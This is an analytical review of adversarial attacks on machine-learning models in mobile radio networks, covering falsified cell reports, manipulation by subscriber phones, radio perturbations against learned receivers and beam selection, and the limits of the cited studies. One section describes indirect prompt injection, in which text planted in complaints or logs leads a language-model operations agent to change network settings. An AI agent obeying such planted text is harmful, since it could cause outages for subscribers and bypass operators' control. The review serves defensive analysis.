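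At ε = 0.1, the accuracy of the spectrogram model fell from 98 percent to 0, and that of the measurement model fell from 97.9 to 3.7 percent. Random guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time, so the attacker had in effect reversed the models' answers. An attack that only makes jammed channels look clean would not change the correct answers on clean channels. Accuracy near zero therefore implies that either the test used only jammed samples or the attack worked in both directions, and it does not show how often the network would make a wrong decision.

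The network test is more informative about harm. The phone sent data for 180 seconds, with the jammer on for the second half. At ε = 0.1, the attack lowered throughput and raised the error rate compared with a run in which the detector worked normally. The one-step attack reduced throughput slightly more than the five-step attack, which Chiejina and colleagues attribute to the extra time five steps take. Retraining the victim model by distillation recovered almost all of the lost accuracy in these tests.

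The conditions favoured the attacker. The jammer ran at a high gain of 30 to 40 decibels so that a wrong decision would hurt the network, and the controller used a simplified interface to the base station. Chiejina and colleagues assumed that the attacker had access to the database, citing the openness of O-RAN, and did not demonstrate a break-in. They also call the assumption of full knowledge "highly practical". That seems too strong for a third-party application, whose developer would not normally receive a competitor's model. Gajjar and colleagues later obtained comparable results without that knowledge, which answers this objection but not the one about write access.

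An attacker with write access may not need adversarial machine learning. She could overwrite a jammed record with an old one from a clean channel, and even a perfectly robust model would then classify the old record correctly and miss the jamming. A small, calculated change is harder for a monitoring system to notice, though Chiejina and colleagues say that a person could see the difference in a spectrogram even at ε = 0.03. The experiment mainly gives operators a reason to control who can write to the database. It shows much less about how easily an application could gain write access on a well-configured controller.

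### An untrusted cell that sends false reports

If several companies run cells under a shared controller, each supplies it with telemetry as part of its normal role. Traffic steering, which decides which cell should serve which phone, depends on such reports, so a company that falsifies its own cell's reports can influence the decision without breaking into the controller.

Researchers built this attack in 2025 and named it APATE. A malicious cell falsifies the key performance indicators it reports, which makes the traffic-steering function send it more phones than it should get. On their testbed, the cell received 248.5 percent more phones than it would have without the attack, or about 3.5 times as many.

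A company might do this to increase its revenue, if its share depends on the traffic it carries, or to harm a competitor whose cells lose customers. It might also want to degrade service by attracting more phones than its cell can handle. The result measures how many phones moved but not how much service quality they lost, which would depend on the cell's spare capacity.

The usual protections do not address this attacker. For the core network, 3GPP assumes that different operators' networks are in different trust zones, and it requires protection for messages that cross between zones. This protection can show which operator sent a message and that nobody altered it in transit. The malicious cell's reports would pass both checks because they are authentic messages from a legitimate participant. In this respect the dishonest cell operator is like the subscriber with a modified phone, except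 that she falsifies figures for a whole cell.

The same researchers built a detector called MARRS, based on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then restore it. If an autoencoder has learned from normal data, it restores normal reports well and abnormal ones badly, so a large error is a warning. MARRS also has a form of memory suited to sequences. It learns how reports from across the network fit together, so it can flag a cell whose figures look believable alone but contradict its neighbours' reports. The detector reached an accuracy of 99.2 percent and an F1 score of 0.978, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attacks that were caught.

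Those figures make the detector look better than it would in daily use. If both come from the same test data, they imply that roughly 18 percent of that data was malicious. If half of the errors were false alarms, the detector would raise a false alarm on about 0.5 percent of normal samples. In a network where one sample in 10,000 was malicious, that would be about 50 false alarms for every malicious sample. An operator could still use the detector by reacting only to repeated alarms about the same cell, since a company that wants extra traffic has to keep falsifying its reports. An attacker who knew about the detector might settle for a smaller gain that was harder to notice.

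### Attacker positions and the breaches on record

The ways into the network give six positions from which someone could attack its models.

| Position | What she can read or change | Main cost to her | How far anyone has demonstrated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device owner | Her phone's reports and traffic; she sees only effects on her own connection | A subscription and a modified phone | Open to any customer |
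| Radio transmitter | The signals that phones and base stations receive | Equipment, a place within range and the risk that someone locates her | Open to anyone with the equipment |
| Untrusted cell operator | All reports from her own cell | Running a cell and an agreement to join the network | Testbed attack on traffic steering |
| Application supplier | Telemetry from many cells, and write access if her role allows it | An application that an operator will admit, or a compromised supplier | Laboratory attacks on O-RAN applications |
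| Insider at the operator or vendor | Models, thresholds or training data, depending on her job | A job, and the risk that logs identify her | Comes with the job |
| Intruder in the operator's systems | Whatever the stolen account or infected machine can reach | Getting in, then moving on to the radio network | Reached in real breaches, apart from the last step |

The table's estimates of the effort each attacker needs are rough, and they follow a different order from the damage each could do. A device owner needs the least effort, but she influences the model through few of its inputs. An intruder could do far more but would probably need skill, time and luck. The application supplier deserves more attention than her absence from closed equipment would suggest, because she has an unusual combination of broad access and a legitimate reason to be there. Where an rApp sets policy for closed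 base stations, a malicious supplier could affect those stations without reaching the models inside them.

Attackers have got into operators' systems. Gajjar and colleagues cite a breach at the Japanese company NTT Com, in which hackers accessed information about nearly 18,000 organisations. At SK Telecom in South Korea, malware led to the leak of 26.96 million user records, followed by government fines and mandatory security upgrades. The third case was an exposure at Virgin Media O2 in Britain, where poor access controls and a misconfigured 4G network revealed the locations and types of customers' devices.

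The NTT Com breach seems to have had ordinary causes, possibly including stolen credentials, weak multi-factor authentication, missing updates or misconfigured devices. At an industry congress in 2025, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that basic flaws such as default passwords cause a large proportion of security breaches at telecom companies. This supports the advice in Ericsson's paper to treat general cybersecurity controls as the first line of defence for learned components too.

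As Gajjar and colleagues describe them, all three breaches exposed information and none involved a machine learning model or a RAN controller, so they do not show that anyone has tampered with a network's models. Customer records and radio control are normally in different systems, so an intruder who reaches the customer records still has to find a way into radio control. Gajjar and colleagues argue that similar lapses could give unauthorised applications access to critical RAN data. That is plausible, because the lapses are general failures of access control, but these incidents are not evidence for it.

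The evidence on attacks against the models is separate and comes entirely from research. Chiejina and colleagues used a laboratory network, Gajjar and colleagues a testbed and an emulator, and Apruzzese and colleagues prototypes from published papers. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest a possible attack path from a stolen password to a falsified forecast, but no single study has followed it from end to end.

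A lack of public reports of such attacks would be weak evidence that they do not happen. Stolen customer records tend to come to light when someone sells or publishes them, or when the law requires the company to tell its customers. But a manipulated traffic forecast slows some people's connections for an evening, which looks like ordinary congestion. To tell the difference, an operator would have to keep the model's inputs and outputs and compare them with the actual traffic.

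### Do language-model agents add a new way in?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text, chooses a step and carries it out through other software. In network operations, an agent could read alarms, logs and customer complaints, look for the cause of a fault, and then propose a configuration change or make it directly.

This would give outsiders a new kind of access, because a language model receives instructions and data as text in the same stream. Text that an attacker has written can therefore act as an instruction, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The attacker would need to put the text somewhere the agent reads it, such as a complaint form, a device name that appears in a log or a document from a supplier, but would not need a modified phone or a radio.

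The boundary around the base station would offer little help, because the station accepts changes from an authenticated maintenance system and the agent would work through that system with valid credentials. The station could not distinguish an engineer's request from one caused by a sentence planted in a complaint, so an outsider who could write only text would gain part of an insider's access. If the agent ran as an rApp, O-RAN's role-based permissions could restrict which settings it may change, but they could not detect whether planted text had caused a change.

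The severity of such an attack depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that only reads and summarises could mislead an engineer, who might notice. One that can lower a cell's power or raise an energy-saving threshold without approval could cause an outage even though the forecasting model was working correctly. These conclusions come from how such agents work, not from a recorded attack on an operator, so they don't show how likely an attack is. They suggest that an operator should give an agent narrow permissions, require approval for changes that affect coverage, and treat every text field that outsiders can fill in as a possible input to the network.

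## What can an attacker do with ordinary phones that obey the protocol?

A subscriber with a modified phone has the least access of anyone who might attack a base station's models, but she is the hardest to keep out because the operator sells her a connection. She can influence a model only by sending traffic and reports that the network accepts as valid. How much this restricts her depends on which features the model computes from this traffic and these reports, and on how those features depend on one another.

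### Changing the numbers and changing the traffic

The difference between feature space, the numbers a model takes as input, and problem space, the traffic or signals behind them, matters because the network can compute features from traffic but the reverse isn't always possible. Each sequence of packets produces one set of feature values, but many sequences may produce the same values, and some values match no possible sequence. For this reason, in *Amoeba*, a study of disguised internet traffic, Liu, Diallo and Patras (2023) consider attacks on features alone impractical against network classifiers.

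In an invented example, a phone sends a web server 10 packets totaling 1,200 bytes and receives 8 packets totaling 6,000 bytes, all within 2 seconds. A network slicing model uses a summary of the connection to classify it as active, meaning a person is using it, or background, meaning the phone is only checking for updates. The attacker wants a background connection to look active, so she tries to add 20 packets and 2,000 bytes.

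| Feature | Original | Numbers edited directly | Traffic changed on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of phone address | Internal | Internal | Internal |
| Server port | 443 | 443 | 443 |
| Packets | 18 | 38 | 48 |
| Bytes from the phone | 1,200 | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Bytes from the server | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,400 |
| Total bytes | 7,200 | 9,200 | 9,600 |
| Duration | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |

The edited numbers describe an impossible connection, because the bytes in the two directions no longer add up to the total. If the phone actually sends 20 more packets of 100 bytes, the byte counts add up, but the server also replies with ten 40-byte acknowledgements and the connection lasts a second longer. The address and port stay fixed because the phone's owner doesn't set them.

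These side effects can determine whether the attack works. Suppose the model has learned to classify a connection as active above about 18 packets a second. The edited numbers give a rate of 19, which would fool the model, but the real traffic reaches only 16, which would not. The attacker could send packets faster, but she would first have to guess that the model uses packet rate.

Traffic also limits the direction of a change. Liu and colleagues' attacker has to deliver her original data, so she may split, pad or delay a packet but may not drop any of its content. If packet *i* has size p and she sends it as several pieces of sizes p̃₁, p̃₂ and so on, then

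p̃₁ + p̃₂ + … ≥ p,

and the first piece cannot leave before the original packet would have. Byte counts and durations can therefore grow but not shrink. There is no upper limit, since padding does not change what the recipient reads. A subscriber who only wants to mislead a model has no data to protect, so she can also send less than usual or nothing at all.

The values in radio reports are similarly linked. A phone reports both the power and the quality of the signal it receives, and when Apruzzese and colleagues falsified the power, they had to adjust the quality to match. But a false report uses no more battery or data allowance than a true one, whereas extra packets use both.

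### Do protocol rules make a model robust?

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) found that models trained on network data are not harder to fool than models trained on images, even though protocol rules limit how an attacker can change the data. They trained small neural networks to sort summaries of connections into normal traffic and several kinds of attack, using two public datasets with 41 and 48 features.

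In the experiment, the attacker knew the model. Her algorithm looked for the feature whose change would move the model's answer furthest towards "normal", changed it, and checked the result against the rules of the transport protocol. If the new value belonged to a service that runs only over TCP and the connection used UDP, the algorithm switched the connection to TCP and cleared every feature that no longer fit. More than 95 percent of the altered connections fooled the models, about the same rate as for images. On the dataset with 41 features, the algorithm changed about four on average.

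The team then tested how few features an attacker needs. They repeated the attack while holding random sets of features fixed, producing 17.7 million altered connections. The success rate began to fall when the number of features the attacker controlled fell to about 12 of 41. With only five, it was still slightly below 50 percent. In a separate experiment, the team built universal perturbations that obeyed the protocol. In some cases, changing the same three features fooled the model on more than 80 percent of the test inputs.

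These figures probably overstate what an attacker could do with real traffic. The rules list the values that each feature may take under a given protocol, so they cannot express a relation such as "the total equals the sum of both directions". The impossible connection in the table above would satisfy these rules. The team also edited summaries and sent no packets. One of the most common changes set the service to IRC, an old chat protocol, because nearly all IRC connections in the dataset were harmless. But an attack on a web server is no longer the same attack if it moves to a chat service. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check whether an altered attack still works, so they ran the test with untouchable features.

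The models were already weak, with about 77 and 75 percent accuracy on ordinary test data. The result is good evidence that simple protocol rules do not protect a fragile model. It is weaker evidence of how many features a phone's owner would need to control, because she does not know the model and cannot choose which features she controls.

A year later, a team with the same lead author (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) came close to the opposite conclusion in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*. They had a program learn the rules from recorded data. The program starts with every rule it can formulate and deletes each one that some recorded example breaks. If two yes-or-no features always have the same value in the data, for instance, the surviving rules require them to match. Up to 82 percent of the adversarial examples from standard algorithms broke the learned rules, so a system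 could have discarded them without consulting the model. When the team forced the examples to comply, the models' accuracy rose by up to 34 percent.

The findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The 2020 algorithm followed a few loose rules throughout its search, while the 2021 work applied richer rules to examples generated mostly without regard to them. Both headline figures are best cases, and both come from recorded data. An operator that enforced learned rules might also reject legitimate customers with unusual phones. A rule is kept if no recorded example breaks it, so it may forbid rare but legitimate traffic, and the 2021 paper proves that the strictest set of rules amounts to memorising the training data.

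*A No-Defense Defense* argues that an attacker can hardly change such features one by one. This argument also applies only to attacks that ignore the protocol, and does not cover what an attacker can do by obeying it from the start.

Liu and colleagues built such an attacker to help people get around censorship. The "attacker" is a user whose encrypted connection a censor's classifier would otherwise block. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, reshapes each packet as it leaves. It receives a reward when the classifier lets the traffic through and a penalty for added data and delay. Every connection it produces can be transmitted and still carries the user's data.

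The team recorded connections to 25,000 websites, with and without each of two anti-censorship tools, and trained six kinds of classifier on the recordings. The classifiers were almost perfect without the attack, but failed about 94 percent of the time on average against the reshaped traffic. The attack's padding made up as much as 64.8 percent of the transmitted data, or about 1.8 bytes for every useful byte, and its delays made up at most about 10 percent of the total time.

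These results show that traffic can obey every protocol rule and still defeat an accurate classifier. They carry over poorly to a base station, because the agent learned from the classifier's decisions over 300,000 training steps. When the researchers hid 90 percent of the decisions, leaving about 30,000, the average success rate was still 79 percent. A subscriber who somehow obtained one usable decision a minute would need about three weeks to collect that many, or less with more phones. In three weeks, the operator might update the model and the radio conditions would certainly change. The agent also shaped traffic in both directions, which requires control of a server as well as a phone. This is a small obstacle because anyone can rent a server, so an attacker can sometimes influence the byte counts from the server too.

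### Six network models attacked from a phone

The attackers in these experiments knew the model or could learn from its decisions. Apruzzese and colleagues tested what a myopic attacker can do, one who sees neither the model nor its output and has to guess. They rebuilt six models from the research literature and changed the recorded data in ways a phone could have. The table gives the results for attacks at decision time.

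| Task of the model | Data | What the attacker changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort connections for slicing | Real traffic from a university campus; 13 features | Packets and bytes | Strong effect on some of her six devices, little on others |
| Predict channel quality from other measurements | Synthetic; 16 features | Reported signal power, packets, bytes | False power reports cut accuracy significantly; packets alone and bytes alone had no effect |
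| Predict channel quality from past reports | Real traces from a mobile operator; last 30 reports | One report a minute | Errors built up, especially when she reported the lowest value |
| Recognise a signal's modulation, the way it encodes bits | Synthetic; 256 signal measurements | 25 to 100 of the measurements | Strong changes defeated both models tested |
| Divide transmit power among phones | Simulated; positions of 20 phones | Position of one or two phones | Other phones in the cell lost 3 to 20 percent of their spectral efficiency |
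| Choose a slice from service requirements | Synthetic; 8 features | Hour and day | No effect |

False reports about the radio link had more effect than extra traffic where both were available. In the second case, the model estimated channel quality for moments when the phone had not reported it, using measurements that arrive more often. One of these is signal power, which is different from channel quality but closely related to it. The researchers replaced signal power with random values from the same dataset, so the attack needed no calculation. Increasing packets and bytes together had more effect when the increase was small, which Apruzzese and colleagues call almost counterintuitive and do not explain.

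In the third case, a few false reports affected many predictions because the model read the last 30 reports, one per second, to predict the next. The attacker falsified one report a minute for ten minutes, about 1 percent of the data by the researchers' count. Each false value stayed in the model's input for 30 predictions, so the ten reports affected about 300 of some 600 predictions. The model also updated itself on each new report, which could carry the error further. Reporting the lowest possible value did much more damage than shifting the true value by up to three steps, so an attacker limited to small changes, as in most image attacks, would have done less harm.

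In the first case, the attacker guessed by padding her devices' packets with random bytes. The classifier's performance dropped sharply for three of the six devices but only slightly for the other three, and she had no way to learn which guesses had worked. More devices would give her more guesses, as long as the operator did not notice a group of them behaving alike.

The fifth case measured damage to the network as well as to the model. A neural network decided how much power to allocate to each phone, based on the positions the phones reported, in a system with many antennas at each base station. The simulation had four base stations with five phones each. One attacker reported positions increasingly far from her base station without moving. The network gave her more power, and her spectral efficiency, the amount of data a link carries per unit of spectrum, rose by about 3 percent. The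 other phones in her cell lost between 3 and 20 percent, and phones in neighbouring cells lost a little. With two attackers in different cells, the average in some cells rose slightly, but the network as a whole did worse.

The neural network made no mistake in the usual sense, because it calculated the right power for the positions it received. That power was wrong only for the real mobile network, where the phone had not moved. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the attack as working through *unsuccessful* adversarial examples. A test that checks whether a model's output fits its input would have found no fault. Training the model to resist small perturbations would not obviously help either, since a phone at the reported position would need more power.

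#### How much is lost by guessing

Apruzzese and colleagues compared two of their cases with earlier attacks on the same kind of model. For modulation recognition, they added disturbances to 25, 50 or 100 randomly chosen measurements and, in a worst case, to the 25 most important ones. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, withstood this better than a neural network. An earlier white-box attack that could alter all 256 measurements did severe damage at a fixed strength. In another study, the attacker had to reach the receiver through a radio channel. The black-box version of that attack did much less damage, though it improved when the attacker could sense the victim's signal. The physical path between attacker and model thus also took away much of the stronger attackers' advantage.

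In the earlier attack on power allocation, the attacker controlled all 20 phones and moved their positions by centimetres. This could reduce spectral efficiency by up to 60 percent with full knowledge of the model and by up to 20 percent with queries alone. The researchers were surprised that a single guessing phone could cause a similar loss to the query-based attack. The comparison somewhat overstates the strength of guessing, because its 20 percent is the loss of the worst-affected phone in one cell, and the guessing phone claimed to be much further from its true position than a few centimetres.

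An attacker may gain little from knowing a model's parameters if they can control an input closely related to what the model predicts, such as signal power or past channel reports.

#### The model that resisted

The sixth case is the slicing model that relies on values set by the network, where the attacker could change only the hour and the day. Apruzzese and colleagues call the system secure by design, but only against this attacker. When they let an insider alter the permitted packet delay, even small changes reduced accuracy, but altering the permitted packet loss had no effect.

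There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the model had perfect accuracy on synthetic data, which suggests that a few of the features almost determine the right slice. A model for a harder task might rely on weak signals, including those that subscribers supply. Second, the features include the device's category, which Apruzzese and colleagues count among the values that only the network controls. Phones report their own capabilities to the network, so a modified phone might be able to misstate its category unless the operator checks it against another record. An operator who wants to use only features that subscribers cannot influence would therefore have to trace each one to the equipment that first produced it.

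### What the recorded data leave open

None of the six models came from a working network, and all the data were public. Using public data lets other teams repeat the tests and meant the researchers could not build a dataset to suit their attack. The results show which weaknesses are possible in designs that operators might adopt, but give little evidence of how common or severe those weaknesses are in working networks.

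Some of the datasets do not closely resemble mobile network traffic. The campus traffic dates from 2013 and was collected for research on detecting infected computers. More than 95 percent of its connections are background traffic, so a classifier could reach that accuracy by labeling everything "background". The real operator traces contain only about 2,400 samples. For a phone on the move, the researchers used a streaming trace because they could not get acceptable predictions from the more irregular download trace. Their result therefore applies to conditions in which the model worked well, and a false report may have a larger or smaller effect where predictions are already poor.

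Recorded data also does not change in response to an attack. When the researchers raised the number of packets in the second case, they recomputed the average gap between packets. A live base station would also have had to allocate more radio capacity for the extra traffic, and the model used several counts of that capacity as inputs. Changing packets and bytes alone had no effect in the experiment, but it might have had one if all the linked values had changed too. Conversely, a live network might have reduced an attack's effect by rejecting an implausible report or by using other software to limit the resulting decision.

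Most of the results also cover only the model's output. Subscribers notice a drop in accuracy only if it changes what the network does. For example, a base station that receives a bad estimate of channel quality may correct itself after a few failed transmissions. Only the power allocation case measured the effect on a physical quantity, and that was in simulation.

These experiments date from 2022 and earlier, before vendors began to sell learned link adaptation. Commercial products may use better models, more careful input checks or both. A success rate against a random forest trained on 27,000 synthetic samples therefore doesn't show whether a false channel report still works against these products, which would have to be tested directly.

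### An attacker who tells the truth

In the attacks on channel prediction and power allocation, the phone falsely reported its received signal or location, so a network with another way to measure the same quantity could in principle detect the attack. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes an attacker whose devices leave no such discrepancy, because they create a real condition, such as a heavy load or a bad channel, and report it accurately.

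An attacker with ordinary phones can change the real state of the cell and have the phones report it honestly. These reports pass the network's cryptographic checks, as do false reports from a phone that lies about the state. Comparing reports with the base station's own measurements could expose the false ones, but the honest reports would match because the base station would also measure the changed state. Al-Eryani notes that authenticating a channel "does not confer truthfulness of its content", but even a perfect test of truthfulness would not flag the honest reports.

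The correct output changes along with the input in this attack, so the attack is not evasion as defined for the others. A load-balancing model that moves users out of a crowded cell is working correctly. The attacker exploits the fact that a correct response can still leave other people worse off.

Suppose a cell can carry 100 megabits per second, its users need 50, and the network starts moving people to a neighbouring cell when the load passes 70. An attacker brings ten phones that each download at 2.5 megabits per second. The load rises to 75, and the network moves some users away. They may land in a cell with a weaker signal or little spare capacity. The attacker used only free capacity, so users would have lost nothing if the network had not responded. In an hour, the ten phones download about 11 gigabytes in total, which a few ordinary subscriptions can cover.

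An attacker can easily create a bad channel by putting a phone in a metal box. The phone receives a weak signal and reports it accurately, so the base station uses a slower, more robust transmission rate that takes more radio capacity per bit. If the phone keeps requesting data, it uses a larger share of the cell's capacity than the same requests would from a phone by an open window.

Neither example requires machine learning in the network. A fixed threshold would have moved the users in the first case too. Learning matters more when the model makes a forecast, because a forecast assumes that the near future will follow from the recent past, and the attacker decides whether her phones' traffic does. Her phones can produce steady, genuine traffic until the network has planned around it and then stop. Every measurement was accurate, but the forecast is wrong. She can also keep her phones quiet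 in an area where she intends to create a load later. Such a forecast error does real harm only if the network acts on it and cannot quickly undo the action, as might happen when it has switched a cell off.

An attacker whose phones obey the protocol can create load only by carrying real traffic, at the right place and for as long as the effect should last. Doubling the load takes twice the data. She can therefore make a smaller range of changes than an attacker whose phones lie about their signal, and the number of devices she can bring, which an operator can estimate, limits that range.

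The two attacks also need different remedies. In the power allocation case, Apruzzese and colleagues note that verifying phones' positions would defeat the false reports but would add expense and delay. Verification would not stop an accomplice who actually carried her phone to the edge of the cell. The network would spend more power on her and less on others, as it does for any honest customer at the edge.

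Al-Eryani argues that truthful manipulation is dangerous but does not measure the danger. The paper's theorems cover only an attacker who falsifies some of the measurements that a safety monitor reads. Al-Eryani notes that a safety architecture can contain a truthful attacker, because she changes the real state of the network and leaves its measurements accurate. The monitor can then detect the network approaching an unsafe condition and step in. So the claim that truthful manipulation is the strongest attack is convincing with respect to authentication, but not in general. Still, the monitor would step in only near the limits of safe operation, and moving a few dozen people to a slower cell might never bring the network close to them.

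No single report from these phones is suspicious, so a defender has to look for patterns across many devices. Phones that arrive together, load the same cell and stop at the same moment would stand out on a quiet evening, but they would be much harder to pick out beside a stadium, where thousands of honest customers do the same thing at the end of every match.

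## What can an attacker do with a radio transmitter?

An attacker with a radio transmitter needs no subscription and no valid messages, because an antenna picks up any energy that reaches it in its frequency band. But she has less control over a model's input than a phone's owner does, because the air and the receiver's processing change her signal before it reaches the model.

### Why access control does not help

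A receiver can check the integrity of a phone's measurement reports only after it has turned the radio wave into bits. A model that helps with this conversion therefore processes its input before any cryptographic check.

Some of the inputs are pilots, known symbols that the transmitter sends at agreed positions. The receiver uses them to estimate how the channel distorts signals, and it needs this estimate to decode data. If an attacker transmits at the same time as a pilot, the receiver attributes the combined distortion to the channel.

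A learned receiver takes the disturbed signal directly as input, while an interference classifier takes an image of the signal or the resulting error rates. A network scheduler uses reports from phones that measured the disturbed signal. These phones are honest, and their reports pass every check. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) makes the same point about compressed channel reports. Error checking can ensure that the phone's bits arrive correctly, but not that the phone computed them from an accurate channel estimate.

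### What the perturbation must survive

Suppose a transmitter sends the symbol x on frequency k, and the attacker sends z on the same frequency at the same time. The receiver gets

y_k = H_k x_k + G_k z_k + w_k,

where H is the channel from the legitimate transmitter, G the channel from the attacker and w the noise. This is the equation of Zhai and colleagues reduced to one antenna on each transmitter. With several antennas, each product becomes a sum over them. The perturbation that reaches the receiver is δ_k = G_k z_k. Many studies let the attacker choose δ, but a real one can choose only z.

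To make a particular δ arrive, she would have to know G and use the most power at the frequencies where her channel is weakest. She could estimate G by listening to a phone that sent and received on the same frequency, but many networks use separate frequencies for the two directions. The channel also changes as the phone moves. At 2 GHz, the frequency Zhai and colleagues simulated, the wavelength is 15 centimetres. A person walking covers half of that in about 50 milliseconds, which can be enough to alter the channel where signals arrive by many reflected paths.

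The attack is just as sensitive to timing. The simulated signal spans 1,024 frequencies spaced 15 kHz apart. A timing error of 67 nanoseconds, the time a radio wave takes to travel 20 metres, rotates the perturbation by a full turn between the lowest frequency and the highest, so a pattern that depends on exact phases arrives as a different pattern. Most simulations assume that the attacker is synchronised. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, name the lack of synchronisation and the channel's effect on the attacker's noise as the challenges peculiar to radio, and they designed an attack called RAFA to overcome both.

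The receiver's processing then removes part of what is left. When Zhai and colleagues added random noise to the pilots, the error in the phone's channel estimate more than quadrupled. After the phone compressed the estimate and the base station restored it, the error was only about 13 percent larger than without the noise. This is likely because the compression network has learned what real channels look like and discards much of what does not fit.

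Like the myopic subscriber, a radio attacker normally cannot see the model's output. *On Attacking Future 5G Networks with Adversarial Examples* (2022), a survey, compares her method to radio jamming and says that the result is usually similar too, a lower data rate for customers. Evaluations therefore have to compare a crafted signal with plain noise jamming at the same power. Studies state that power as a perturbation-to-signal ratio in decibels. At 0 dB the perturbation and the signal have equal power, at −10 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power, and each increase of 3 dB about doubles the ratio.

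### Learned receivers

*Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens* (Usama, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) simulated a radio link in which neural networks replace both the transmitter and the receiver. An attacker with full knowledge of the model caused at least as many block errors with a crafted signal as with a known jamming attack. Applying 200 of the same perturbations to a second link, whose model the attacker did not know, reduced the receiver's accuracy from 95 to nearly 80 percent. The simulated channel only added noise, so the perturbations were not tested on a changing G, and the second test did not include a jammer.

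A fully learned link is still a research design. A more likely product is a neural receiver inside a base station that decodes ordinary 5G signals from phones. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026), which has two authors at Nokia, tests attacks on two such receivers in simulation, one with about 4.9 million parameters and the other with about 0.6 million.

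The standard gradient-based attacks did no better than noise of equal power. They failed because of the error-correcting decoder behind the neural network, which works in ten rounds. Each round shrinks the gradient by a factor of 10 to 100, until almost nothing is left for the attacker to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients* had described the same effect in image classifiers. When Saini and colleagues aimed the attack at the values that enter the decoder, it worked, so the earlier failure was not evidence of robustness.

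The perturbations were designed on one set of simulated channels and tested on others, as an attacker who prepares in advance would have to do. On the larger receiver, half of all data blocks failed at a ratio of −10 dB. Plain noise did the same damage only at −1.5 dB, which is about seven times as much power. Noise had no visible effect at −8 dB or below, but at 0 dB it made nearly every block fail, so the crafted signal no longer had an advantage.

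The factor of seven comes from an experiment in which Saini and colleagues added the perturbation at the receiver's antennas with perfect timing, and the attacker knew the receiver's parameters. They state that the result is not a realisable over-the-air attack. The noise jammer used for comparison also spread its energy evenly over all 14 time symbols, while the successful perturbations put most of theirs into the symbols that carry pilots. A jammer who put the same energy into only two symbols would be seven times as strong there, and would need the published pilot positions but no neural network. The study did not test such a jammer, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the learned receiver's weakness and how much from targeting the pilots.

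Measurements on real radios are rare. *Magmaw*, a paper by Chang, Sun and colleagues accepted at a 2025 security conference, attacks learned links that carry several types of data, including images. An unofficial copy of the project's code lists results from software-defined radios, which process signals in software. Chang and colleagues report that a black-box attack lowered the quality of received images from 33.30 to 25.81 dB, a five- to sixfold increase in squared error. It is unclear from the listing whether a cable or antennas connected the radios, and no jammer is included. One of the paper's two case studies concerns an encrypted channel. Encryption hides the content but cannot keep added energy out of the receiver.

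### Channel reports and beam selection

Learned compression of channel reports was one of the first radio functions that researchers attacked. *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback* (2020) describes a white-box attack that did far more damage than jamming. According to Zhai and colleagues, the attack changed the data entering the phone's compression network, and the paper did not model how a transmitter could cause that change.

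Zhai and colleagues simulated the missing step. A base station with 32 antennas sends pilots to a phone, which estimates the channel, compresses the estimate into 208 bits and sends them back. The base station reconstructs the estimate and uses it to aim its transmission. The attacker also has 32 antennas and, on average, an equally good path to the phone. She transmits during the pilots with 40 percent of their energy (−4 dB). She knows the neural networks, the estimator and the pilots, but not the current channel between the base station and the phone. She knows only the statistics of her own channel to the phone, such as the phone's direction and the strength of the direct path.

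The results below are for a direct path ten times as strong as all reflections combined. The base station would get an error of 1 if it assumed there was no channel.

| Signal from the attacker | Error in the restored channel | Data rate (bit/s/Hz) | Loss of rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 3.29 | – |
| Noise in all directions | 0.09 | 3.28 | under 1% |
| Noise in a beam aimed at the phone | 0.36 | 2.99 | 9% |
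| Signal designed against the conventional estimator | 0.66 | 2.66 | 19% |
| Signal designed against the whole chain | 1.21 | 2.43 | 26% |

The crafted signal does far more damage than undirected noise, but much of that gap comes from aiming. Aimed noise is the fairer comparison because it reached the phone with almost the same energy as the crafted signal. It caused a 9 percent loss, against 26 percent for the crafted signal. In the fourth row, the attacker designed the signal without using the neural networks. That signal disturbed the phone's own estimate more than the full attack did, but did less damage in the end because the compression removed part of the error. An attacker who knew only the conventional part of the phone's processing could still cause roughly three quarters of the full attack's loss.

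The attack depended heavily on a direct path from the attacker to the phone. When her signal reached the phone only by reflections, the same attacker reduced the rate by about 2 percent. When Zhai and colleagues gave her the exact state of her channel, the loss rose to 29 percent, but an attacker would have to obtain that information again whenever the channel changed. Errors in the channel statistics mattered less, and a signal designed for a weaker direct path than the real one still caused most of the loss.

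Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that attacks on the return link, which carries the compressed bits to the base station, were ineffective under the conditions tested. The vulnerable step is therefore the pilot measurement, which conventional channel reports also depend on.

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction*, simulated an attack on beam selection, in which a phone measures the signal strength of 12 beams and predicts the best of 24. The attacker knew the model and the measured values. At power ratios between −40 and −20 dB, the attacker's perturbation reduced accuracy far more than noise did. At higher power, the two reduced it by similar amounts.

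That range is hard to take at face value. A perturbation at −20 dB, or 1 percent of received power, changes the power by only about 0.04 dB. Kim and colleagues count it as a strength that the attack works with fluctuations too small for typical hardware to resolve, but this suggests a weakness on a real phone, where such fluctuations may never reach the model. They also added the perturbation to the measured signal strengths instead of sending a signal through a channel.

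Choosing the second-best beam does a phone little harm, so in a second experiment Kim and colleagues had the attacker push the model towards the worst beams. Noise, however strong, made the model choose one of the worst beams at most about half the time. The crafted perturbation could do so more often because it was designed to push the model towards those beams.

### Models that steer the network

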